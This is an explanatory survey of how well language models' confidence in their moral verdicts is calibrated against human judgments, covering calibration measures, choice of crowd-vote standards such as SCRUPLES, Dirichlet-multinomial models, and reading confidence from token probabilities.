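# How well language models' confidence in their own moral judgments is calibrated

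## What it means for confidence in a moral judgment to be calibrated

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model built to judge everyday conduct. Delphi answers "It's rude" to "ignoring a phone call from my friend", but "It's okay" if the call comes during working hours and "It's reasonable" if the two friends have just had a fight. A verdict is a judgment like these, that an act is acceptable, wrong, or worse than another act. Suppose a model gives the verdict that ignoring the call is rude, with a confidence of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is well calibrated if people agree with about 90% of the verdicts it gives at that confidence, and with a matching share at every other level.

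A model's confidence in a moral judgment matters because people and programs act on it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which compares human and model judgments on 1,618 real dilemmas, observes that people increasingly rely on language models for moral advice. Someone deciding whether to apologise to a friend will treat a near-certain verdict of "rude" differently from a hesitant one. Some software agents, which choose and carry out actions by themselves, also use moral verdicts to rule actions out. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the research, describes a 2021 experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues in which a model of commonsense morality steered agents and cut their immoral behaviour by 39% without hurting their performance at the task. If a filter like this blocks actions that the model condemns with confidence above some cutoff,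 its reliability depends on how well that confidence is calibrated.

### From tokens to a verdict

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed list of many thousands. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

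Many different answers can express the same moral verdict, so the probability of one answer is not the model's confidence in the verdict. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models, defines the probability of a choice as the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that express it. Suppose that for the phone call, a model gives "It's rude" a probability of 0.55, "That's rude" 0.20, "Impolite" 0.15, "It's okay" 0.06 and "It's fine" 0.04. The verdict "rude" then has a probability of 0.90 and "okay" has 0.10. A tester who looked only at the most likely answer would record 0.55 and underestimate the model's confidence in "rude". The paper estimates the sum by sampling answers, because nobody can list every possible sequence and several companies do not release token probabilities.

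Testers obtain a confidence in three ways:

- Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the word or symbol that expresses the verdict.
- The agreement rate, also called self-consistency, is the share of repeated sampled answers that give the most common verdict.
- Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase the model gives when a user asks how sure it is.

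Different measures of a model's confidence can give different values for the same verdict. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats GPT-4o's token probabilities and its self-reported confidence as partially independent measures. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure it refers to.

How easily a tester can identify a model's verdict depends on the model's training. Delphi's makers trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations by online workers, so it returns little more than a short verdict. A general chat model is trained on a vast range of text and then trained further to hold a conversation, so it may answer the same question with three paragraphs on friendship, ask for more detail, or refuse. The tester then has to force the model to choose or classify its reply afterwards.

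Special training also increases agreement with the workers. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports that Delphi matched the workers' labels on 92.8% of unseen cases, against 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favors Delphi because the unseen cases come from the same collection as its training data, and both GPT models are now years old. The 92.8% figure measures accuracy; assessing calibration would also require knowing how confident Delphi was in the 7.2% of cases where it disagreed with the workers.

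### Calibration and overconfidence

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) give the usual definition in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*: among all the cases to which a model gives confidence p, its answer should be correct in a share p of them. For moral verdicts, agreement with a human standard takes the place of correctness:

P(verdict agrees with the human standard | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

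The human standard is the set of human judgments against which a tester scores the model's verdicts, such as the majority's answer or the share of people who gave each answer. Because these judgments stand in for correct answers, a model can satisfy the formula perfectly and still be wrong about ethics if the people behind the standard are wrong. Delphi's makers, whose workers were mostly educated white Americans, therefore publish the judgments as those of particular participants and do not vouch for their correctness.

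If a model gives 100 verdicts a confidence of 0.9 and 90 of them agree with the human standard, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 70 agree, it is overconfident by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. An agent that blocked every act the model condemned at 0.9 would then block 30 acts that people accept in every 100 it blocked, rather than the 10 implied by the model's confidence. Testing calibration takes a group of verdicts because a single verdict, such as "It's rude" at 0.9, either matches the majority label or doesn't, and a tester can't tell from either result whether 0.9 was the right number.

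Overconfidence over a whole test is mean confidence minus the share of verdicts that agree with the standard. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) apply this measure to factual and reasoning questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Their 11 models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points. That average combines overconfidence on hard logic problems with underconfidence, in nearly all the models, on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

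Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a measure of overconfidence. Suppose a model gives 0.9 confidence to 100 verdicts, of which 70 agree with the standard, and 0.6 to another 100, of which 80 agree. Mean confidence and the overall share of agreement are both 0.75, so overconfidence is zero, even though the model's confidence is off by 0.2 in each group. Calibration error is 0.2, because it averages the size of the gap across groups of verdicts with similar confidence.

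### Accuracy, ranking and consistency

A calibrated model can be close to useless. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) built *SCRUPLES* from about 32,000 anecdotes on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was in the wrong. In the part whose votes they tabulate, 54.4% of votes were for "the other person is wrong". A program that returned that verdict for every story, always with a confidence of 0.544, would agree with a randomly picked vote 54.4% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated against individual votes. But its accuracy would be poor, and it would be as confident about a theft as about a forgotten birthday.

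This program lacks the ability to give higher confidence to the verdicts that turn out right. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) calls this ability metacognitive sensitivity, a term from psychology, and points out that a model can have high sensitivity with poor calibration, or the reverse. For example, a model might give 0.99 confidence to 60 verdicts that all agree with the human standard, and 0.90 to 40 verdicts that all disagree with it. Its sensitivity is perfect, because every verdict that agrees gets higher confidence than every verdict that doesn't. But it is overconfident by about 0.35, since its mean confidence is 0.954 and only 60% of its verdicts agree.

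Poor calibration is easier to fix than confidence that doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A tester with enough labelled cases can discover that this model is often wrong when it reports 0.90, and convert its numbers accordingly. Conversion can't help the program that returns 0.544 for everything, because its confidence carries no information about which verdicts are wrong.

Consistency, meaning that the model gives the same verdict each time, is another separate property. MINT cites a 2025 study in which Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran seven models on more than 10,000 dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit forum. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4 scored 0.85 against its own earlier answers, and Claude scored 0.89. Agreement between different models never exceeded 0.34. Models that disagree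 this much cannot all match one human standard, however consistent each one is, so a consistent verdict is weak evidence of an accurate one.

Inconsistency harms calibration whenever confidence stays high. If a model answers "rude" with 0.95 confidence under one wording and "okay" with 0.95 confidence under an equivalent wording, at most one verdict can match the majority. The model's mean confidence is then 0.95, but its rate of agreement with the majority is at most 0.5. Scherrer and colleagues single out models that are confident under each wording but inconsistent across wordings as hard to interpret, because they seem to hold a definite belief that depends on how the question is worded.

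### When people disagree

A tester can look up the answer to a trivia question, but can only check an answer about the phone call against people's opinions, which may be divided. Baan and colleagues object that the usual definition of calibration doesn't account for such disagreement, since it treats every answer as either right or wrong.

A small calculation illustrates their objection. If 60% of people call each of 100 acts rude and 40% call it okay, a model that returns "rude" at 0.6 every time matches the human split exactly. All 100 of its verdicts agree with the majority, so it counts as underconfident by 0.4 when scored that way. But if each verdict is scored against one person picked at random, about 60 agree, and the model is calibrated. Baan and colleagues found the same thing with real votes, on a task where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. An ideal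 predictor that reported the exact vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25 against the majority, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary model.

Adjusting a model's confidence to fit the majority label can make it less well calibrated against individual labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with artificial data in which the labels for one cluster of cases are split 70 to 30. A standard correction cut the calibration error against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

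A second difficulty is that a confidence score can mean two different things. Lourie and colleagues observe that a probability of 0.5 can mean an even chance that everyone picks a verdict, or certainty that half of them do. Likewise, a 0.6 on "rude" may reflect a tentative prediction that people find the act rude, or a confident prediction that six in ten do. Researchers call uncertainty about the answer epistemic, and uncertainty that belongs to the question or to the people judging it aleatoric. More or better training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but not disagreement among people.

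Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer of their models to output a probability distribution over all possible vote shares instead of a single probability. If the model has learned that people are split 60 to 40, the distribution has a narrow peak near 0.6. If the model is uncertain how people would vote, the distribution is wide or concentrated near 0 and 1. These distributions can have the same average, and an ordinary model outputs only the average, so a user can't tell from its 0.6 whether people are split or the model is uncertain. The method requires training the model with a different objective, so someone testing a commercial chat model from outside can't use it.

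Some apparent disagreement comes from missing detail. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses "Who won the championship in 2024?" as an example of a question that leaves too much open for a definite answer. "Ignoring a friend's phone call" also leaves too much open, as Delphi's changes of verdict show. Two people with identical views on friendship may judge it differently if one pictures a busy afternoon and the other an idle evening. A tester can remove this source of disagreement by stating the hour, leaving only disagreement about the norm. Another reason to add the detail is that uncertainty estimates from token probabilities and from self-consistency both degrade significantly on ambiguous questions, according to *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a study of medical question answering.

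Studies disagree on whether models become less confident where people are split. Scherrer and colleagues found that most of their 28 models were uncertain in scenarios designed to be ambiguous. Russo and colleagues asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. The shares were close where people nearly all agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the GPT models were off by about 0.34 on average, and even the best-performing models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) similarly found that models very rarely declined to choose which patient should receive a kidney, although human respondents frequently did.

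Russo and colleagues' result is the stronger evidence on this point, because they compared the models with counts of human votes, while Scherrer and colleagues relied on a label of high or low ambiguity for each scenario. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies.

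## Choosing the human standard to check confidence against

Before computing a calibration error, a tester has to decide which human judgments to compare the model with. The usual options are the majority label, the vote share of many judges, and the agreed label on a set of acts that excludes any the judges dispute. The choice can change which model looks better calibrated. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one copy of a small language model on majority labels and another on vote shares, using the sentence-pair votes that Baan and colleagues studied. The copy trained on majority labels had the lower calibration error when scored against majority labels (0.036 versus 0.098) but the higher error when scored against vote shares (0.090 versus 0.031).

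### What a confidence of 0.8 means

If the standard is the majority's verdict, a well-calibrated model's verdicts should match it in 80% of the cases where the model's confidence is 0.8. This standard ignores the size of the majority, so an act that 51 of 100 judges condemn gets the same label as one that 99 condemn. With few judges, the label can also misrepresent the wider population. If 60% of people would call an act wrong, a random panel of five will still have a majority for "okay" 32% of the time.

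When the standard is a vote share, a confidence of 0.8 means that 80% of people would give this verdict on this particular act, so a tester can check each act separately. Baan and colleagues propose measuring the error by total variation distance, which for two verdicts is the gap between the model's confidence and the vote share. Checking item by item reveals errors that averaging over groups hides. In their 2022 experiment, a standard correction that rescales all of a model's confidence by one factor cut calibration error against the majority from 0.14 to 0.03. But the mean distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer items than before closely matched the human votes.

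One number can't express both a vote share and the model's own uncertainty. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend using the model's probabilities to represent the human vote shares and estimating the chance of error separately, for instance with a second model trained to predict mistakes. They also warn that a vote share can combine groups with different views. If everyone in one half of a panel says "wrong" and 60% of the other half do, the overall share is 80%, which doesn't match either half.

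When a tester keeps only acts on which nearly all judges agree, a confidence of 0.8 means that the model's verdict should match the agreed answer 80% of the time. Every mismatch is then a clear failure to predict the judges, and scoring against the majority verdict or against the share of judges who gave it makes little difference. But the test leaves out contested acts, where Russo and colleagues found the largest gaps between models and people. Datasets of "clear cut" scenarios have the same limit. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) describes the ETHICS dataset in those terms. A small panel can also make a contested act look agreed. If one person in five accepts an act, five randomly chosen judges will still all call it wrong 33% of the time.

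### Who voted in SCRUPLES

*SCRUPLES*, a dataset by Lourie and colleagues, contains two kinds of vote. One kind is on its Anecdotes, 32,766 stories posted to the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole between November 2018 and April 2019, which drew 626,714 votes. Commenters choose among five verdicts: the author is in the wrong, the other person is, everyone is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. In one story, the author shut the door on a salesman before he could speak, and all seven voters blamed the salesman. The median story has eight votes, but some have thousands.

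The Dilemmas are 10,000 random pairs of actions taken from the stories' titles. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, picked the less ethical action in each pair. Each pair has five votes, or ten in the parts set aside for evaluation. In one pair, all five workers judged telling a mother to keep her toddler quiet in a library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. Lourie and colleagues screened the workers with a method that rates reliability by agreement with other workers, which may have excluded some people with sincere minority views.

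Forum voters may also influence one another, so a hundred of their votes may carry less information than a hundred cast privately. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to a story, partly to keep the votes independent, but users can read other comments before voting. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from the same forum, then showed some of them how the forum had voted. Among those who saw the votes, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed verdict or lost confidence, compared with 5.3% in a control group that didn't see them. The participants saw percentages rather than comments, so the size of the effect on the forum itself is unknown.

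### How many votes a vote share needs

Suppose four of five judges call one act wrong, and 80 of 100 call another act wrong. Both vote shares are 0.8, but the five votes are a much noisier guide to what the whole community would say. If judges vote independently, the standard error of a vote share p from N votes is √(p(1 − p)/N):

- 4 of 5: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5) ≈ 0.18
- 80 of 100: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

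If a model's confidence in "wrong" is 0.65, it is within one standard error of the five-vote share, so those votes are little evidence against it. It is nearly four standard errors from the hundred-vote share, which is strong evidence that 0.65 is too low. Small panels also make a perfect model look less accurate than it is. If the community's true share is 0.8 and the model outputs 0.8, the vote shares of five-judge panels will differ from its output by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.03 for hundred-judge panels.

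The number of judges a tester needs depends on the purpose. In simulations with 1,000 items, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that telling two models apart by their mean absolute error took at least 25 judges per item. For training, Kohli found that a model needed about 10 votes per item to match human vote shares overall, but 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people. The median *SCRUPLES* story has eight votes, fewer than any of these figures.

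A tester with many votes per item can measure sampling noise directly. Baan and colleagues drew two random sets of 20 votes per item from the 100 available and treated each set's vote shares as a model's predictions. The two sets had almost the same pattern of errors, but a real model's errors reached much higher values, so sampling noise could not explain them.

### The Dirichlet-multinomial model

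Lourie and colleagues gave their models a final layer that outputs a distribution over vote shares. It combines two standard statistical tools. One of them, the multinomial, describes the votes. If a share p of the community would call an act wrong, the votes of N randomly chosen members behave like N tosses of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability p. The multinomial extends this to any number of possible verdicts.

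The Dirichlet describes the model's uncertainty about p. It has one positive number, α, for each verdict. A verdict's average share is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum makes the distribution narrower. Three settings with the same average show the difference:

| α for "wrong" and "okay" | Average share for "wrong" | Standard deviation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 0.8 | 0.04 | About four in five people say "wrong" |
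| 8 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.12 | Most people probably say "wrong", but the size of the majority is unclear |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.28 | People nearly all agree, probably on "wrong" |

An ordinary last layer computes a score z for each verdict and then applies softmax, which takes e^z for each score and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. The Dirichlet layer skips the division and uses the e^z values as the αs. Dividing by the total would turn every row of the table into 0.8 and 0.2.

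Training adjusts the αs to make the observed votes as probable as possible. For vote counts Y₁, Y₂ and so on, adding up to N, the probability averaged over all possible shares is:

P(Y) = [N! / ∏ Yⱼ!] × [Γ(A) / Γ(N + A)] × ∏ [Γ(Yⱼ + αⱼ) / Γ(αⱼ)]

Here A is the sum of the αs, ∏ means multiplying over the verdicts, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula's factorials don't involve α, so training code can omit them, and the paper's misprint of them is harmless.

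The probability that all five judges say "wrong" is 0.61 with αs of 0.8 and 0.2, but only 0.34 with αs of 80 and 20. The probability that four say "wrong" and one disagrees is 0.13 with the small αs and 0.40 with the large ones. A unanimous panel is therefore evidence for the small αs, and a four-to-one split is evidence for the large ones, even though both settings have the same average.

The new layer improved prediction only slightly. Lourie and colleagues scored models by cross-entropy, which rises when a model gives low probability to the verdicts people chose. On the test stories, the layer lowered cross-entropy from 1.046 to 1.030 for RoBERTa, the best model they tried. An ordinary softmax trained on vote shares did equally well on the development data, which suggests that the benefit came from using every vote instead of the majority label. Cross-entropy against vote shares depends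 only on the average prediction, so these scores don't show whether the widths of the distributions are accurate.

### The best score a model could reach

Disagreement among judges limits how well any model can score. Imagine an oracle that knows the exact share of the community behind each verdict, but not how the particular judges in the dataset voted. It will still miss some of their votes. Lourie and colleagues' BEST estimator works out the oracle's score from the votes alone:

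1. Fit a single Dirichlet to the vote counts of the whole dataset, to describe how shares vary from case to case.
2. For each case, add its vote counts to the fitted αs. The result is a Dirichlet over the shares that could plausibly lie behind those votes.
3. Draw a set of shares from it, and score them against the actual votes as if a model had predicted them.
4. Repeat this 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores.

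If the fitted αs were 1 and 1, a vote of four to one would give αs of 5 and 2, with an average share of 0.71. A vote of 80 to 20 would give αs of 81 and 21, with an average share of 0.79. The majority's share of the votes is 0.8 in both cases, but the first average is further from it because five votes are weaker evidence than 100.

On the Dilemmas, BEST put the ceiling at 0.846 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.783, which is much closer to the ceiling than to 1. On the Anecdotes, the ceiling was 0.707 and the best model scored 0.305. These models are years old, but the ceiling depends on the votes, so it also applies to new models tested on the same data. BEST works with most metrics, so testers can also use it to estimate how far a perfect model's predictions would appear to be from the recorded vote shares.

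A simpler approach is to treat the average minority share as the unavoidable error rate. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this tends to underestimate the error when the number of votes is limited, especially near an even split. For example, if a community divides 50 to 50, an ideal model disagrees with a random judge half the time. But a panel of five always has a majority of at least three, so its minority share averages only 0.31. BEST reduces this problem by drawing plausible shares instead of using the raw ones, and in simulations its estimates were within about 3% of the true ceiling. It assumes that judges vote independently and that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict. Neither assumption is safe on a forum where users can read each other's comments and some stories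 attract far more attention.

### Whether crowd votes are the right target

Talat and colleagues object to treating moral judgment as something a crowd can estimate. They contrast it with a famous contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the real weight, which a scale can confirm. Nothing comparable can confirm a moral verdict, and the average view may be a prejudice. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. They also point out that some of Delphi's judgments aren't moral ones. For example, "It's bad" is health advice when it refers to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy.

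Even if moral questions have right answers, the judges' errors may not average out, because averaging can't remove a prejudice that most judges share. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that annotators' mistakes generally bias the calibration error even when a true label exists, and that neither a larger test set nor a majority vote reliably removes the bias.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 scored verdicts against a reference standard. They argue that moral ground truth is unavailable except in extreme cases, and that different ways of combining people's judgments produce different standards. The combined judgments may also contradict each other. Suppose three judges rank three acts from worst to least bad. The first ranks them lying, ghosting, snooping;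 the second ghosting, snooping, lying; and the third snooping, lying, ghosting. Two of the three think lying is worse than ghosting, two think ghosting is worse than snooping, and two think snooping is worse than lying. No model with a consistent ranking can match all three majority labels, which is a problem for paired comparisons like the Dilemmas.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. A tester could check confidence against the acceptable range by counting how often verdicts the model gives with 0.8 confidence fall inside it. People would still have to decide where the range ends, so the tester would still have to choose judges.

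The best reply to these objections is that calling a model calibrated to a crowd is a descriptive claim. Whether about 80% of voters on a forum agree with the verdicts a model gives 0.8 confidence doesn't depend on what morality requires, just as an election forecast can be accurate whoever deserves to win. Lourie and colleagues likewise present *SCRUPLES* as a study of what people judge to be wrong. On this view, a model should predict a community's prejudices accurately too, and the mistake is to treat the predictions as moral guidance.

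This reply fails when someone uses the verdict to decide what to do. Talat and colleagues argue that a model that issues moral judgments is normative whatever its makers intend, because saying "It's wrong" tells people how to act. For a human reader, a developer could turn the verdict back into a description by rewording it as "about 80% of these voters would call this wrong". Rewording doesn't help when a filter uses the verdict to block a software agent's actions, because the filter still imposes the voters' view on everyone the agent deals with.

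Even as a description, the claim covers only the people who voted, at the time they voted. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another. Good calibration on Reddit votes from 2018 and 2019 is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated in a hospital in Lagos or a school in Seoul. To test that, a tester needs votes from the people the model will serve there.

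## Reading confidence from token probabilities

After choosing the judges, a tester needs to measure the model's confidence and compare it with their votes. If the model answers with a single token, the tester can read its confidence from the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, using one run per question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests whether models' choices between moral values are consistent, points out that researchers who study people can only estimate these probabilities by asking repeatedly.

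### The procedure

1. Give each verdict a label that is one token long, such as "1" for "It's rude" and "2" for "It's okay", and ask for the label only.
2. If the software allows it, write the start of the reply, so that a label is the natural next token. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, asked models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" and began each reply with the word "Case".
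3. Take the model's scores for the allowed labels at that position. These raw scores are called logits.
4. Apply a softmax to those scores alone, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.
5. Check how much probability the model gave to all other tokens.

With two labels whose scores are l₁ and l₂, step 4 is:

p(1) = e^l₁ / (e^l₁ + e^l₂)

The model's verdict is the label with the higher probability, and that probability is its confidence. Confidence depends only on the gap between the two labels' scores: a gap of 2 gives 0.88, a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 5 gives 0.99. Some companies' interfaces return the logarithms of token probabilities instead of raw scores, and the same formula works on those.

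Step 5 guards against a misleading result. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.10, and the other 0.30 goes to tokens that would start a different reply, such as "It depends". The restricted softmax returns 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 for "rude", which hides the 30% chance that the model wouldn't have picked either label. It would also return 0.86 if the labels had probabilities of 0.006 and 0.001, even though the model would then be almost certain to write something else. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) compares the restriction to an experiment that forces people to pick one of the listed answers. The restriction changes the confidence but never which label ranks highest.

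In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, the two labels together received 98.4% of the probability on average, so counting only those labels discarded very little. If the labels receive much less than that, the tester should rewrite the prompt before trusting the confidence figure.

The procedure also works with more than two verdicts. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) studied how other people's opinions shift models' answers to 78 moral dilemmas. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the study recorded the probability they assigned to each of the seven digits.

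### Choices that change the number

A model may split the probability of one answer across several tokens. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space are usually different tokens, and Katz warns that comparing only one form of each answer can mislead. As with whole answers, the tester has to add up the probabilities of the variants. Digits are safer labels because they have fewer variants.

A model can also assign a label high probability for reasons unrelated to its moral judgment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) asked models which of two actions was less ethical, with "Yes" standing for Action 1 and "No" for Action 2. A model that tends to say yes therefore appears to judge Action 1 less ethical, whatever the two actions are.

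The order of the options matters for a similar reason. Suppose a model choosing between "rude" and "okay" gives "rude" 0.90 when it is listed first and 0.40 when it is listed second. A test that used only the first order would report "rude" at 0.90, while one that used only the second would report "okay" at 0.60. Averaging the two orders gives "rude" at 0.65, and the difference between its two probabilities shows how much position affected the model's confidence.

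Temperature is a setting that divides every token's score before the softmax. If two tokens' scores differ by 5, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 0.99 at a temperature of 1 but 0.88 at 2.5. *Do large language models rank moral values?* set the temperature to 1 for models accessed through a company's interface, so that the returned values reflected the models' unscaled probabilities.

Studies use the word "confidence" for different quantities. Kwon and colleagues define it as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the preferred label. A p of 0.9 becomes 0.64 on this scale, and a p of 0.7 becomes 0.16. These values are fine for ranking models, but a tester has to convert them back to p before comparing them with a rate of agreement.

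### Hidden probabilities and written reasoning

This procedure only works if the company releases the model's token probabilities. *Beyond Sycophancy* used them for every model it tested except Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which they weren't available. For that model, it sampled 20 answers per dilemma and calculated the share that gave each answer, so every estimate was a multiple of 0.05.

A subtler problem is that many current models write out an argument before they answer, and the probability of the answer token depends on all the text before it. Once the model has written "so ignoring the call was rude", the label "rude" is nearly certain to follow.

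Suppose that 60% of the arguments a model might write end in "rude" and 40% in "okay", and that the model then gives the label matching its argument a probability of 0.99. A tester who reads the last token's probability will record 0.99 every time, but the model's overall probability of answering "rude" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60.

Preventing the model from reasoning first makes the token probability meaningful again, but that probability applies to the model's immediate verdict, which may differ from the one users see after the model has reasoned. To measure confidence when a model reasons first, the tester has to sample whole answers.

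### Confidence on the Moral Machine dilemmas

Of the studies discussed here, the one by Kwon and colleagues, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, has the largest set of token-probability measurements on moral questions. They used dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The dilemmas vary along nine dimensions, including the number of lives, age, gender, social status, and whether the car has to swerve. They generated 1,000 scenarios for each dimension and ran them on 32 open models from six families.

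Confidence varied more from model to model than from dimension to dimension. Most Gemma models were highly confident and Llama models tended to be less so, whatever the dilemma was about. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are close to undecided on whether the car should swerve or stay in its lane, whereas most models were about equally confident on both. A model calibrated to people's vote shares would be much less confident about swerving than about saving more lives, so this suggests poor calibration, although the study didn't calculate a calibration error.

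Kwon and colleagues then tried to make the models less certain with dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but the researchers kept it on while the models answered, removing 5% or 10% of the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others.

To see whether this brought models closer to people, they estimated how much each of the nine attributes raises the chance that someone is spared, once for people and once for each model. The alignment score is the straight-line distance between the two sets of nine numbers, so lower is better. With 10% dropout, Llama-3.1-70B improved from 0.703 to 0.550, but Qwen2.5-14B got worse, from 0.958 to 1.066. Of the 32 models, 24 moved closer to people, seven moved further away and one didn't change.

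Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence makes models' decisions more human. Their own uncertainty measures don't support that explanation. They use binary entropy, which is 1 when the two labels are equally likely and 0 when one is certain:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Three quantities follow from it:

- Total entropy is the entropy of the average probability over all scenarios.
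- Conditional entropy is the average of the entropies in the individual scenarios.
- Mutual information is total entropy minus conditional entropy.

Dropout raised total entropy and mutual information but left conditional entropy almost unchanged. Conditional entropy reflects how unsure a model is about each dilemma, so on average the models remained about as certain of their individual verdicts as before.

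Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the scenario. If a model gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 in every scenario, its total and conditional entropy are both 0.47, so its mutual information is zero. If it instead gives 0.9 to "Case 1" in half the scenarios and to "Case 2" in the rest, total entropy rises to 1 and mutual information to 0.53, but its confidence is still 0.9 every time. Dropout could have produced the observed pattern by weakening a tendency to favour one label. Elsewhere in machine learning, "mutual information" often refers to a different quantity, the disagreement between versions of a model about a single question, which does measure uncertainty.

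The alignment score comes from answers that the models wrote out in a separate set of 10,000 scenarios and ignores token probabilities, so it isn't a calibration error either. Suppose people spare the younger group 75% of the time. One model might give "spare the young" a probability of 0.75 in every scenario, while another gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 every time and spares the young in 75% of scenarios. Both would match people's average preference for the young, despite their different levels of confidence.

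The size of the benefit also depended on the labels. When Kwon and colleagues replaced "Case 1/2" with "Option A/B", the improvement for Llama-3.2-3B shrank from 0.28 to 0.11. They report that the improvement for Qwen2.5-3B grew from 0.29 to 0.53, but their main table gives the original improvement as 0.50, so the effect of relabelling on that model is unclear.

### Token probabilities against crowd votes

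Senthilkumar and colleagues compared token probabilities with human votes, using the Dilemmas and Anecdotes from *SCRUPLES*. They tested three small open models before and after fine-tuning them on the votes, with GPT-4o as a baseline. All four models are now old, but the study is still useful for learning how to read such scores.

Its main measure is cross-entropy. For one pair of actions, where v₁ and v₂ are the shares of judges who condemned each action and p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities, the loss is:

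loss = −(v₁ ln p₁ + v₂ ln p₂)

A model that always answers 50/50 has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693, no matter how people voted. A loss above 0.693 means the model's probabilities were, on average, worse than answering 50/50 every time.

One of the study's printed examples asks which is less ethical, posting amateur work on a piano forum (Action 1) or being mad at a boyfriend for not trusting the writer about where she is (Action 2). Of the human votes, 20% went to Action 1 and 80% to Action 2. The losses below follow from the printed probabilities:

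| Prediction | Probability for Action 2 | Matches the majority? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact vote share | 80% | Yes | 0.50 |
| Always 50/50 | 50% | No verdict | 0.69 |
| Llama | 24.6% | No | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | Yes | 1.25 |
| Mistral | 5.2% | No | 2.37 |
| Zephyr | 1.8% | No | 3.20 |

Senthilkumar and colleagues comment that GPT-4 excelled on this example, and its loss against the majority label was only 0.002. But it did worse than a 50/50 guess when measured against the vote share, because it gave almost no probability to the verdict that one in five judges reached. It also did slightly worse on this measure than Llama, which chose the wrong action but was less confident.

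Across all the Dilemmas, the three open models scored between 0.709 and 0.743 before fine-tuning, worse than the 0.693 that always predicting 50/50 would score. GPT-4o scored 0.669, a little better than 50/50. Fine-tuning improved the open models' scores, but only Llama finished below 0.693, at 0.684. On the Anecdotes, which the study reduced to "right" or "wrong", the fine-tuned models scored between 0.601 and 0.665. Beating 50/50 means less there if the votes lean one way overall, because always predicting the overall split would beat it too.

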